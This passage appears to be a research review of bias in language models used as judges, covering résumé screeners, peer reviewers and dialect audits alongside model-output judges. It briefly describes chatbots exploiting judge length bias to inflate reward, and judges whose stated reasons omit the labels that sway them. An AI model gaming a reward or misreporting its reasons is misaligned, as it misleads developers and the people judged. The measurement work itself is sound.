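# Shared failure modes of language models judging humans and judging other models

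## How language models judge people and other models, and how bias is measured

A large language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Anyone can give such a model a document and ask for a verdict. Some people use models to score job applicants, students or paper authors based on the documents they submit. Developers also use them to score text written by models, so that they can rank chatbots or train new ones. In both uses, researchers have found that irrelevant features affect the scores. These are mostly names, dialect and document length when a model judges people, and the order of the answers, their length, and whether the judge wrote one of them when it judges outputs.

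Researchers have mostly studied how language models judge people separately from how they judge other models. If the failures share causes, a fix that works for one kind of judgment may also work for the other. Testing this requires a measure of bias that applies to both.

### A résumé screener and an answer judge

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tests fourteen models on a very simple screening task, with output randomness set to zero. The prompt tells the model to act as an HR manager and gives it a real job posting and an invented candidate's education and work history. The model must reply with one lowercase word, "yes" to offer a phone interview or "no" to decline, and may not explain its answer. Commercial screening software is more elaborate, and its use is widespread. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Claims Journal, 2026)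 mentions surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring.

The standard set-up for judging outputs comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The judge, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, read a question and two chatbots' answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B, and picked the better one or declared a tie. For example, one question was about how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4 preferred the answer that gave three clear examples to the one that repeated itself about the money supply, and explained why. Across thousands of votes, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Model judges are appealing because human votes are slow and expensive to collect.

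### Three ways of putting the question

In a rating, the judge sees and scores a single item. The yes-or-no screener gives ratings on a two-point scale. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had models rate applicants for teaching posts in Texas from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). In a pairwise choice, the judge picks one of two items, and in a ranking, it puts several in order.

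Zheng and colleagues note that ratings can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. But comparing every pair among n items takes n(n − 1)/2 questions, which is 45 for ten applicants and 4,950 for a hundred. Any format with more than one item must also present the items in some order, which gives the judge a cue that is absent when it rates one item alone. Pairwise formats must also either allow ties or require the judge to pick one item, which is called a forced choice.

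Studies of how models judge people and studies of how they judge other models tend to use different question formats. Both hiring audits above use ratings, while *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses pairwise choices to test ten of the twelve judge biases in its benchmark, CALM. So when a bias appears in one kind of judging but not the other, the question format may be the reason.

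### From verdict to training signal

Verdicts on outputs do more than fill leaderboards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a chatbot towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, score highly. It starts with a chatbot writing two answers to the same prompt. A person, or a judge standing in for one, picks the better answer. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them. This is typically, as Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, describe it, a language model with a single score in place of its text output. The usual fit assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

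P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that the scores rise.

Suppose the judge making the choices has a mild length bias and picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The reward model fits that pattern by giving the longer answer an unintended bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The chatbot can then raise its score on every prompt by writing more. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for straying far from its starting point, which limits the drift but doesn't remove the incentive. Lukassen and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that real reward models favour longer answers.

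A judge's bias can affect training even if it never changes which option wins. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models refitted to return a probability for each option instead of text. Under four of their cues, including a fake citation and a swapped order, the typical model kept its choice but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts. Counting winners misses these shifts, but they enter the reward in full if a developer trains on the probability.

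The chat models that screen résumés have usually gone through training of this kind, and Gaebler and colleagues suspect that it can leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. A fault in how one model judges outputs might therefore affect how the next generation of models judges people. This is a conjecture, but it is one reason to study the two uses together.

### Bias as a counterfactual

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare groups' pass rates. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish how often each race and gender group passes, relative to the group that passes most often. US regulators treat a ratio of 80% or less as a warning sign. Gaebler and colleagues calculated these ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of 801 real applicants, and the result depended on the pass mark. Black and Hispanic applicants passed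 more often than White applicants with a pass mark of 5, less often with a pass mark of 4, and about equally often with a pass mark of 3. The estimates were imprecise, but even with more data, the ratios could not be used to tell whether a gap came from differences in the applicants' qualifications or from a fault in the judge.

The way out is to hold the item fixed and change only the cue. Write s(x) for the judge's verdict on item x, expressed as a number, and T for an edit that changes one cue and nothing else. An unbiased judge satisfies

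E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

where E is the average over all items and over any randomness in the judge. The bias is the difference between the two sides. A paired audit estimates it by submitting both versions and comparing the verdicts.

Economists used a similar method long before language models. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés that were randomly assigned Black-sounding or White-sounding names. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Gao and colleagues put the same gap at about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5%, which sounds much smaller, so it matters whether a study reports a relative or an absolute difference.

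An employer would probably notice the same résumé under two names, but a model that starts afresh with each request can't compare them, so researchers can test it with matched applications. Gao and colleagues used pairs of résumés with the same education, work history, age and gender, changing only the name. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of every real application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, changing names, pronouns and other details that indicated race or gender. They then asked the models to state the applicant's race and gender, to check that the changes were detectable. In most cases, the answer matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

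Zheng and colleagues ran the same experiment with a different cue. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced two answers of similar quality, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. Here T is the swap in order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, did so for only 23.8% and favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. Renaming the assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2%, so part of its apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the label "Assistant A".

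### The same sum for names and for order

Two hypothetical audits each contain 100 pairs. In the first, a screener reads each résumé once under name 1 and once under name 2, and s is 1 when it answers "yes". In the second, a judge compares answers X and Y, once with X shown first and once with X shown second. It must choose one of them, and s is 1 when it picks X.

| | Screener: name 1, then name 2 | Judge: X first, then X second |
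|---|---|---|
| s = 1 both times | 40 | 35 |
| s = 0 both times | 50 | 35 |
| s = 1 only before the edit (b) | 7 | 24 |
| s = 1 only after the edit (c) | 3 | 6 |
| Bias: (b − c)/100 | 4 points | 18 points |
| Changed verdicts: (b + c)/100 | 10% | 30% |

The screener approves 47 résumés under name 1 and 43 under name 2, a callback gap of 4 points. The judge picks X 59 times when X is shown first and 41 times when it is shown second, a position bias of 18 points. The formula (b − c)/N, where N is the number of pairs, gives both figures.

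The last two rows of the table measure different things. Gao and colleagues report the net gap. Ye and colleagues report a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that the edit leaves unchanged, which would be 90% for this screener and 70% for this judge. A screener could have a low robustness rate and no net gap if a name helped some applicants and hurt just as many others. It would satisfy the equation on average, but some applicants would still lose interviews because of their names.

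Some verdicts also change by chance. Lukassen and colleagues therefore send the original prompt twice, subtract the share of verdicts that change on the repeat, and call what remains the excess. If 4 of the screener's 100 verdicts change on the repeat, its excess is 10 − 4 = 6 in 100. By this measure, position bias has shrunk a lot since Zheng and colleagues' paper. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance in each of five judges from 2026, compared with 37 in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in the older GPT-4o.

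### CALM's twelve biases

CALM applies the before-and-after test to many cues. Ye and colleagues designed it only for answers, so the right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for each cue in an application or a submitted paper.

| Bias in CALM | What the test does | Nearest equivalent in judging people |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Swaps the answers | Place in the list of applicants |
| Verbosity | Lengthens an answer without improving it | A padded résumé |
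| Compassion fade | Names the models behind the answers | A famous university or employer |
| Bandwagon | Claims that most people prefer one answer | Other reviewers' opinions |
| Distraction | Adds an irrelevant remark, such as a love of pasta | Hobbies |
| Authority | Adds a fake citation | An impressive-sounding reference |
| Sentiment | Rewrites an answer in an emotional tone | The tone of a cover letter |
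| Diversity | States an identity for the answer's author | A name, or another sign of group |
| Refinement awareness | Reveals that the answer is a revision | A note that a paper is a resubmission |
| Fallacy oversight | Breaks the reasoning but keeps the result | A career history that does not add up |
| Chain of thought | Has the judge reason step by step first | The same instruction to a screener |
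| Self-enhancement | Has the judge score its own answer | A résumé that the judge wrote |

The last three rows do not fit the equation. Broken reasoning makes an answer worse, so the verdict should change. For chain of thought, Ye and colleagues compare the judge's accuracy with and without it. For self-enhancement, they compare the judge's score for its own answer with the scores other models give the same answer.

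The rest depend on T changing only the cue, which is difficult. A name can suggest social class as well as race, although Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class. CALM used GPT-4-Turbo to make answers more emotional, and Lukassen and colleagues warn that it may have also changed their clarity. They also added a neutral note, "software engineer", as a control for the identity notes, because any extra sentence might change a verdict.

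The measured effect also depends on which answer carries the cue. CALM attaches its fake citations to the worse answer. When Lukassen and colleagues did the same, the typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, because it marked down whichever answer carried the citation. With the citation on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. Testing only CALM's arrangement would have made this bias look like an improvement.

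### Where the two uses differ

Researchers can check a model's judgments of maths answers for accuracy as well as consistency, because each answer is right or wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted an incorrect maths answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. Job applicants have no reference solution. Gaebler and colleagues did not try to establish whether the models' ratings matched the candidates' real qualifications, and it is hard to see how they could have. A paired audit in hiring can show that a judge treats equally qualified candidates differently, but not that it picks the right people.

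A paired test can also miss a real problem. If software deletes every name before scoring, an audit that swaps names will find no difference, but the software may still mark down employment gaps, which are more common among people who have been ill. For this reason, Gaebler and colleagues call the paired test a conservative measure of unequal impact.

Bias in judging people and bias in judging models also harm different people. An applicant rejected by a biased model loses an interview and may never learn that a model read the application. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a biased judge of outputs can distort the rankings of models. That does a little harm to each of many people, including developers, customers who choose models by those rankings, and everyone who uses a chatbot trained on the judge's verdicts.

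Courts and regulators are concerned with how hiring tools treat applicants. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 a US federal judge let most claims proceed in a proposed class action against Workday, a maker of hiring software, over alleged discrimination against Black, female, older and disabled applicants. Workday denies the claims and says its tools do not make hiring decisions. In November it asked the court to refuse class status and to break up an age-discrimination collective of more than 15,000 people. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires risk management, data governance and human oversight for them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment postponed these requirements to 2 December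 2027 for standalone systems, including recruitment tools, and to August 2028 for other high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

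## Names, institutions and other labels attached to the work

A résumé lists a name and a college, a paper lists its authors and their university, and a benchmark answer may include a note about who or what wrote it. An auditor can change any of these labels without changing the work, so they are the easiest cues to test, whether the model is judging people or other models. Researchers have studied names most, because names suggest race and gender, and employment law forbids discrimination on either basis.

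### Names in embedding models

In one of the best-known audits of names, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on the open model Mistral-7B. An embedding model doesn't write text. It turns a document into a long list of numbers, and documents about similar things get similar lists. A screener can embed a job description and a pile of résumés, then keep the résumés closest to the job description. Wilson and Caliskan did this with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put different first names at the top of each résumé, always followed by Williams, a surname shared by roughly equal numbers of Black and White Americans. For each job, they kept the closest 10% of résumés.

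They then tested, for each model and occupation, whether one group's names appeared significantly more often among the selected résumés. White-associated names were favored in 85.1% of the race tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. These are percentages of tests, not résumés, so they measure how consistently the models favored a group, not how strongly. Men's names were favored in 51.9% of the gender tests and women's in 11.1%. White men's names were favored in every test that compared them with Black men's.

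In follow-up experiments, Wilson and Caliskan cut each résumé down to a name and a job title. The share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and the whole increase came from tests that favoured women. The share of race tests favouring Black names also rose, to 33.3%. A name makes up more of a short document, so it has a larger effect, though not always in the same direction.

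The other experiment tested whether the result depended on how common the names were. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names, to mirror the US population. These frequencies came from a large collection of text used as a stand-in for Mistral's private training data. With equally common names the result reversed, and Black names led in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. Much of the apparent preference for White names may therefore have been a preference for familiar ones. The matched test better explains the bias, but the main test is a better guide to what would happen to a real applicant called Latisha, because her name is rarer than most White names.

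### Names in chat models

Gao and colleagues asked fourteen chat models for yes-or-no callback decisions and measured the size of the racial gap. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The models date from May 2023 to April 2026. The only one from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, called back candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical candidates with Black-sounding names.

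That figure rests on a small part of the data. In 22,628 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer. In 953 pairs it said "yes" only to the White-named candidate, and in 443 only to the Black-named one. The gap is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 0.0212

or 2.12 points. McNemar's test checks whether so lopsided a split could be luck. It ignores the pairs with equal answers, which favour nobody, and treats the rest as tosses of a fair coin. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is

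χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

where the subtracted 1 is a small correction for working with whole counts. If the name made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty. Put in terms of coins, 1,396 fair tosses should give about 698 heads, give or take 19, and 953 is more than thirteen times that margin away. The four pairs for a posting share the same job and so are not fully independent. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole postings, which put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points with 95% confidence.

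GPT-3.5-turbo answered "yes" for 91% of candidates, including roughly 92 in 100 with White names and 90 in 100 with Black names. The difference in callbacks is slight, but it is proportionally larger for rejections, at about 10 in 100 Black-named candidates against 8 in 100 White-named ones. The gap also exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found among human recruiters at large US companies, in the field experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their template.

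Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, lose significance after a correction for testing fourteen models. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B showed the largest reversal, 3.01 points, preferring the Black-named candidate in 2,183 pairs and the White-named one in 1,460.

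OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different verdicts in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo. These split almost evenly, 1,382 to 1,421, so the net gap was only 0.16 points. Gao and colleagues report no repeat runs of identical profiles, so it is unclear how many of these differences were due to chance.

On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve other models tested, ten favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and two showed no gap. Gao and colleagues write that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and they suspect a common cause in alignment training, the late stage at which developers steer a model towards the behaviour they want. Their tables only weakly support this. The correlation is about 0.31 across the thirteen models with both figures, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo, so the two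 gaps are almost uncorrelated among the later models. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap and no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B has the largest race gap and an unremarkable gender gap. The contrast between generations also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only older model.

GPT-3.5 leaned towards White and male names in one audit but away from them in another. In the second, Gaebler and colleagues gave eight models real applications for teaching jobs. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 was about average among the eight.

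Gaebler and colleagues tested whether their result held when they changed the experiment. They reworded the prompt by having a model translate it into a foreign language and back. They dropped the step in which the model summarises the candidate and, in a separate run, the interview transcripts. They added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and they replaced the diverse Texas school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 leaned the same way each time, so none of these changes alone explains why their result conflicts with that of Gao and colleagues. The remaining possible explanations are the occupation, the five-point scale, the choice of names and the exact version of GPT-3.5.

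Audits may well reach different results because they use different names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, describes work by Tonneau and colleagues covering 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the signal. In another preregistered audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), no demographic effect survived correction for multiple tests. In recent chat models, a name usually changes hiring decisions by at most a few percentage points on average, and the effect does not consistently favor the same group.

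### Colleges, universities and publication records

Labels that signal status have more predictable effects. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) changed both the names and the colleges on the same résumés. Twelve models rated how well each candidate matched a job, from 1 to 10, across 40 occupations. Meta's first LLaMA model showed significant gender bias in about 60% of occupations and racial bias in about 80%, but both had almost vanished by LLaMA-3. College bias was more common across the models, and it rose from 20% of occupations in LLaMA-3 to 40% in LLaMA-3.1. GPT-4o showed almost no bias from either names or colleges.

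The college result doesn't measure prestige alone, because the replacement colleges included women's colleges and historically Black colleges, which also signal gender and race. Several models scored graduates of these colleges above Ivy League graduates. The statistical method sets weak effects to exactly zero, so a zero for GPT-4o means that any effect was small.

Peer review gives a cleaner test of standing, since the reviewer has the paper's full text and the author's university is a single line above it. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Half of the papers had been accepted and half rejected. Each prompt contained the full paper and one invented author, who worked either at one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT or Cambridge, or at one of eight lower-ranked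 ones, such as the University of Lagos or Savannah State University. The models rated the papers from 1 to 10.

Most ratings did not change with the institution, but when they did, all nine models favoured the stronger institution more often than the weaker one. On accepted papers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher rating to the stronger institution in 25.2% of comparisons and to the weaker one in 7.4%. The figures were 15.3% and 6.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and 1.7% and 1.1% for Llama 3.1 70B.

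Macharla Vasu and colleagues also computed a "soft" rating. A model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one, and the soft rating is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities:

soft rating = Σ r · P(r), for r from 1 to 10

On soft ratings, Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, preferred the stronger institution in 68.6% of comparisons, against 4.3% on ordinary ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret this as a much stronger bias that alignment training has hidden. But soft ratings have two decimal places, so ties almost disappear and a lead of 0.01 counts as a win, which could explain the increase. The share won by the weaker institution also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%. Among comparisons with a winner, the stronger institution won by about 2.9 to 1 on ordinary ratings and 2.6 to 1 on soft ones. Soft ratings therefore show a preference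 in many more papers, but in this model they don't favor the stronger institution by a larger ratio.

Other marks of standing had similar effects. Some small models rated a paper higher under a senior principal investigator's name than under an undergraduate's in 6 to 15% of cases, and four others did so in more than 25 to 45%. Models favored an author with 100 publications at top venues over one with none in at least 20 to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and rarely did the opposite.

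Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether an author's institution could change an acceptance decision. They set a pass mark that matched the conference's 31.7% acceptance rate when the model saw no author. For QwQ-32B, adding an author from a strong institution lifted 21.4% of the rejected papers over the mark, while adding one from a weak institution lifted 17.5%. Most of the effect came from adding any author at all, and prestige accounted for the difference of about 4 percentage points.

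Some of the measured prestige effect may be due to nationality, because the invented authors' names matched their institution's country and the lower-ranked group included universities in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, avoided this by pairing universities in the same US state: Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. GPT-4o-mini judged ten articles from PNAS, a leading general science journal, both as a journal editor and as a specialist reviewer. The articles appeared under 40 invented author names, which varied independently of the universities, and many repetitions brought the total to 402,500 responses. Howell and colleagues had to disguise the articles first, because GPT-4o-mini could identify who had really written six of the ten.

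A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%, and raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%. The penalty in the editor's score remained significant after correction for multiple testing in the physical, biological and social sciences, while the effect on rejections was barely significant. Race and gender moved the outcomes by 0.3% or less on average. The one robust exception was that women fared worse relative to men at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, by 1.6 percentage points in rejections. As with QwQ-32B, the largest effect came from showing any name and university at all, which cut the reviewer's rejections by 1.7 percentage points, a quarter of the total.

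The 1% penalty is compatible with the win rates in *Justice in Judgment*, though it sounds much smaller. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini and found a net lean towards strong institutions of about 9 comparisons in 100. If the scores in each of those 9 differed by one point, the average penalty was about 0.09 points on a ten-point scale, or close to 1% of a typical score. A penalty of that size would rarely change the decision on a strong paper. The ten PNAS articles had already passed review at a selective journal, and Howell and colleagues expect the effect on rejections to be larger for borderline work.

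Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an evaluation in transplantation research by Shen and colleagues (2025) as evidence that affiliation bias can be weak or not significant, especially in open-source models. By contrast, *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) found that changing only the authority labels changed 39.2% of eight models' recommendations. Those models chose among papers based on titles and abstracts, so they had far less content to go on. The prestige of the journal or conference influenced their choices more than the university did.

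*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which covers ICLR from 2019 to 2025, reports that senior reviewers deciding borderline cases accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution less often than other papers with the same scores. The gap was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, a small baseline for comparison with language models. It may not be due to bias, because the reviewers may have noticed merits not reflected in the scores. An audit that puts different labels on identical papers rules out this explanation.

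### Labels on model answers

When models judge outputs, the equivalent of a university's name is a statement about where an answer came from. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six model judges two answers to the same prompt, each with an invented label such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." The judge had to pick one answer and give a short reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again. They did this for 100 pairs of factual explanations from ELI5, a set of questions people asked on Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a collection for judging creative writing.

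Their measure is how much more often the judge picks the first answer when it has one label than when it has the other, calculated in the same way as the callback gap. The table gives the LitBench results, in percentage points, for the four judges with a complete set of published figures. A positive number means a preference for the label named first. The last column gives the highest rate, across all six judges, at which a judge mentioned the label in its reasons.

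| Label | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B | Most mentions by any judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | 16 | 9 | 71 | 14 | 5% |
| Educated author, not uneducated | 8 | 19 | 65 | 46 | 13% |
| Human, not language model | 16 | 7 | 25 | 11 | 1.5% |
| Older author, not younger | 8 | 7 | 29 | 15 | 0% |
| Male author, not female | −2 | 1 | −6 | −2 | 0% |
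| Black author, not White | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4% |

The date, education, source and age labels all shifted judgments in a consistent direction, sometimes very strongly, but the gender and ethnicity labels did not. The pattern was similar but weaker on ELI5, where the average shift across all cues and judges was 18 points, compared with 23 on LitBench. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that factual questions leave less room for irrelevant cues. An explicit claim of expertise added to the effect of a human label. On ELI5, GPT-4o preferred "human" to "unknown" by 7 points and "expert" to "unknown" by 18.

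These shifts are not directly comparable to the hiring figures, because swapping two labels helps one answer while hurting the other, whereas a callback audit changes one application at a time. The samples are also small. If ten of 100 verdicts change at random, the net figure will typically stray about 3 points from zero. A gender gap as large as the 1.92 points that Gao and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5-turbo would be too small to detect here, so the table rules out only a large gender effect.

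A judge's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether a label affected its choice. Claude 3 Haiku's preference for newer stories reached 71 points, but its reasons never mentioned the date. On ELI5, two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the date in 46% and 57% of their reasons and still shifted by 37 and 32 points. They also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of their reasons, but it had almost no effect on which answer they chose.

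Other cues are easier to spot. Ye and colleagues found that judges openly preferred answers with citations, even fake ones. In the peer-review audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, some reviews explicitly mentioned the university, and one model wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign." Checking for bias by reading a judge's reasons will catch these openly stated cases but miss many of the others.

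### Whether names and source labels act alike

Comparing the effects of names and status labels properly requires showing both to the same judges in the same kind of task. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) come closest to this in *When Names Change Verdicts*. They gave eleven models short cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and medicine, and asked for a decision. Then they changed either the person's name or background, or the prestige of a source. In one finance case, a company's accounts stayed the same while the source of the recommendation changed from "JP Morgan's top analyst" to a retail investor's blog.

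Basu and Chakraborty found that changing the name or background altered 2.2% of decisions, and changing the authority altered 5.8%. Authority had the larger effect in ten of the eleven models. In the control, changing only punctuation or a single synonym altered about 5% of decisions. The name or background therefore had no more effect than trivial rewording, and authority had barely more on average. The authority effect was concentrated in finance, where it reached 22.6%, and hiring, where it reached 10.9%.

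In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of Popov's own texts from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen" or "Document_from_ChatGPT", and each model rated every version 152 times. Compared with a human first name or no name, a chatbot's name changed the average rating by −0.09 for Sol, +0.12 for Sonnet and −0.20 for Argon. Replacing Sergey with Chen changed the average by 0.05 or less. Some of the chatbot names referred to the judge's own model family, a case that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) studies separately.

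Names again had a weaker effect on average, but this pattern doesn't hold for the individual texts. Argon rated an exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name than under Sergey's, and a book extract 0.35 points lower. Those shifts are as large as most of the source-label effects, and they nearly cancel in the average. Four texts are too few to show what made the difference, but a small average doesn't prove that a judge ignores names.

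The most common explanation for why names have less effect on average is that developers have trained their models to disregard race and gender but have hardly tried to do the same for prestige. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the weak effect of demographics to RLHF, and Howell and colleagues say that alignment training has not targeted institutional status. Both infer this from the pattern of results, without examining what developers trained for.

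The reversal in hiring is the best evidence for the role of training. A model that had only become better at ignoring names would show no gap, but some of the later models favour Black or female candidates, which looks like an overcorrection. Howell and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for their invented academics, and it gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. Yet GPT-4o-mini barely distinguished between men and women when it reviewed their papers. We would expect this if training had removed a stereotype from judgments but left it in other writing, although the comparison involves two different models.

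Other results fit less well. The soft ratings in *Justice in Judgment* show no consistent preference for men, though they should if training had merely covered one up. In one comparison, Mistral Small favoured women by 54.0% to 35.6%. Iso and colleagues found that bias linked to colleges, not just names, declined across versions in most model families, although it jumped in LLaMA-3.1. Better models may rely less on every label because they read the rest of the document better.

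Another explanation does not assume that models were trained to disregard names. Outside an experiment, an expert's answer to a factual question is more likely to be right than a stranger's, and a paper from a well-equipped laboratory may be more likely to hold up. The writer's gender or ethnicity predicts almost nothing about either. A model that learned these patterns from ordinary text would respond to the label "expert" and ignore the label "female". Howell and colleagues object that the papers in their audit were identical, so the university could carry no information about them. That is true of the experiment, but GPT-4o-mini had no information showing that the universities were assigned at random.

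This account predicts that source labels should influence a judge less when it can check the content for itself, and some evidence supports that. The shifts were smaller for factual explanations than for stories. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), models looking for logical fallacies gave stable verdicts whether the label was human, AI or a mixture of both, while the labels swayed people. But the account doesn't easily explain Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point preference for a story when it was supposedly from 2025, and it can't explain why hiring models came to favour Black-sounding names.

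Training is therefore a good explanation for what happened to names in hiring. The claim that prestige still matters because nobody trained against it is much less secure, since prestige might matter even after such training. Testing the claim would require one model to judge the same work with both kinds of label, in the same question format, before and after alignment training. None of these audits did this.

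## Dialect and non-native phrasing

An employer can easily delete the name from a résumé, but removing dialect means rewriting the text, because dialect runs through its grammar, vocabulary and spelling. Dialect also appears when models judge other models' outputs, both in users' questions and in the answers a chatbot might give.

Most of the research concerns African American English, which many Black Americans speak and which has consistent rules. In "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", the word "be" means that this happens regularly, so a judge that reads it as a mistake for "am" misunderstands the sentence.

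### The matched-guise test

Since the 1960s, sociolinguists have measured attitudes to dialects by playing listeners recordings of one person speaking in two dialects, or "guises", and asking them to describe the speaker in each recording. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation, and put both versions into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be". They then recorded the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word.

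For an adjective x, the association with the dialect is

q(x) = average of log [P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version)]

over all the pairs. A positive q means that the adjective is likelier after the dialect version. This is a paired audit in which the verdict is a probability.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the models associated with African American English, such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", were more negative than the stereotypes of African Americans recorded in any of four surveys of Americans, the first from 1933. When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the same models associated them with much more positive adjectives, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with only positive ones.

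The models also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When sentencing defendants already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against unusual English can't fully explain these differences.

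Training on human feedback didn't measurably improve how models judged speakers of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models associated with African Americans as a named group rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while those for speakers of the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know to look for open racism, but that the usual feedback data include no examples that would teach a model to treat the dialect and standard American English equally.

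### Later models

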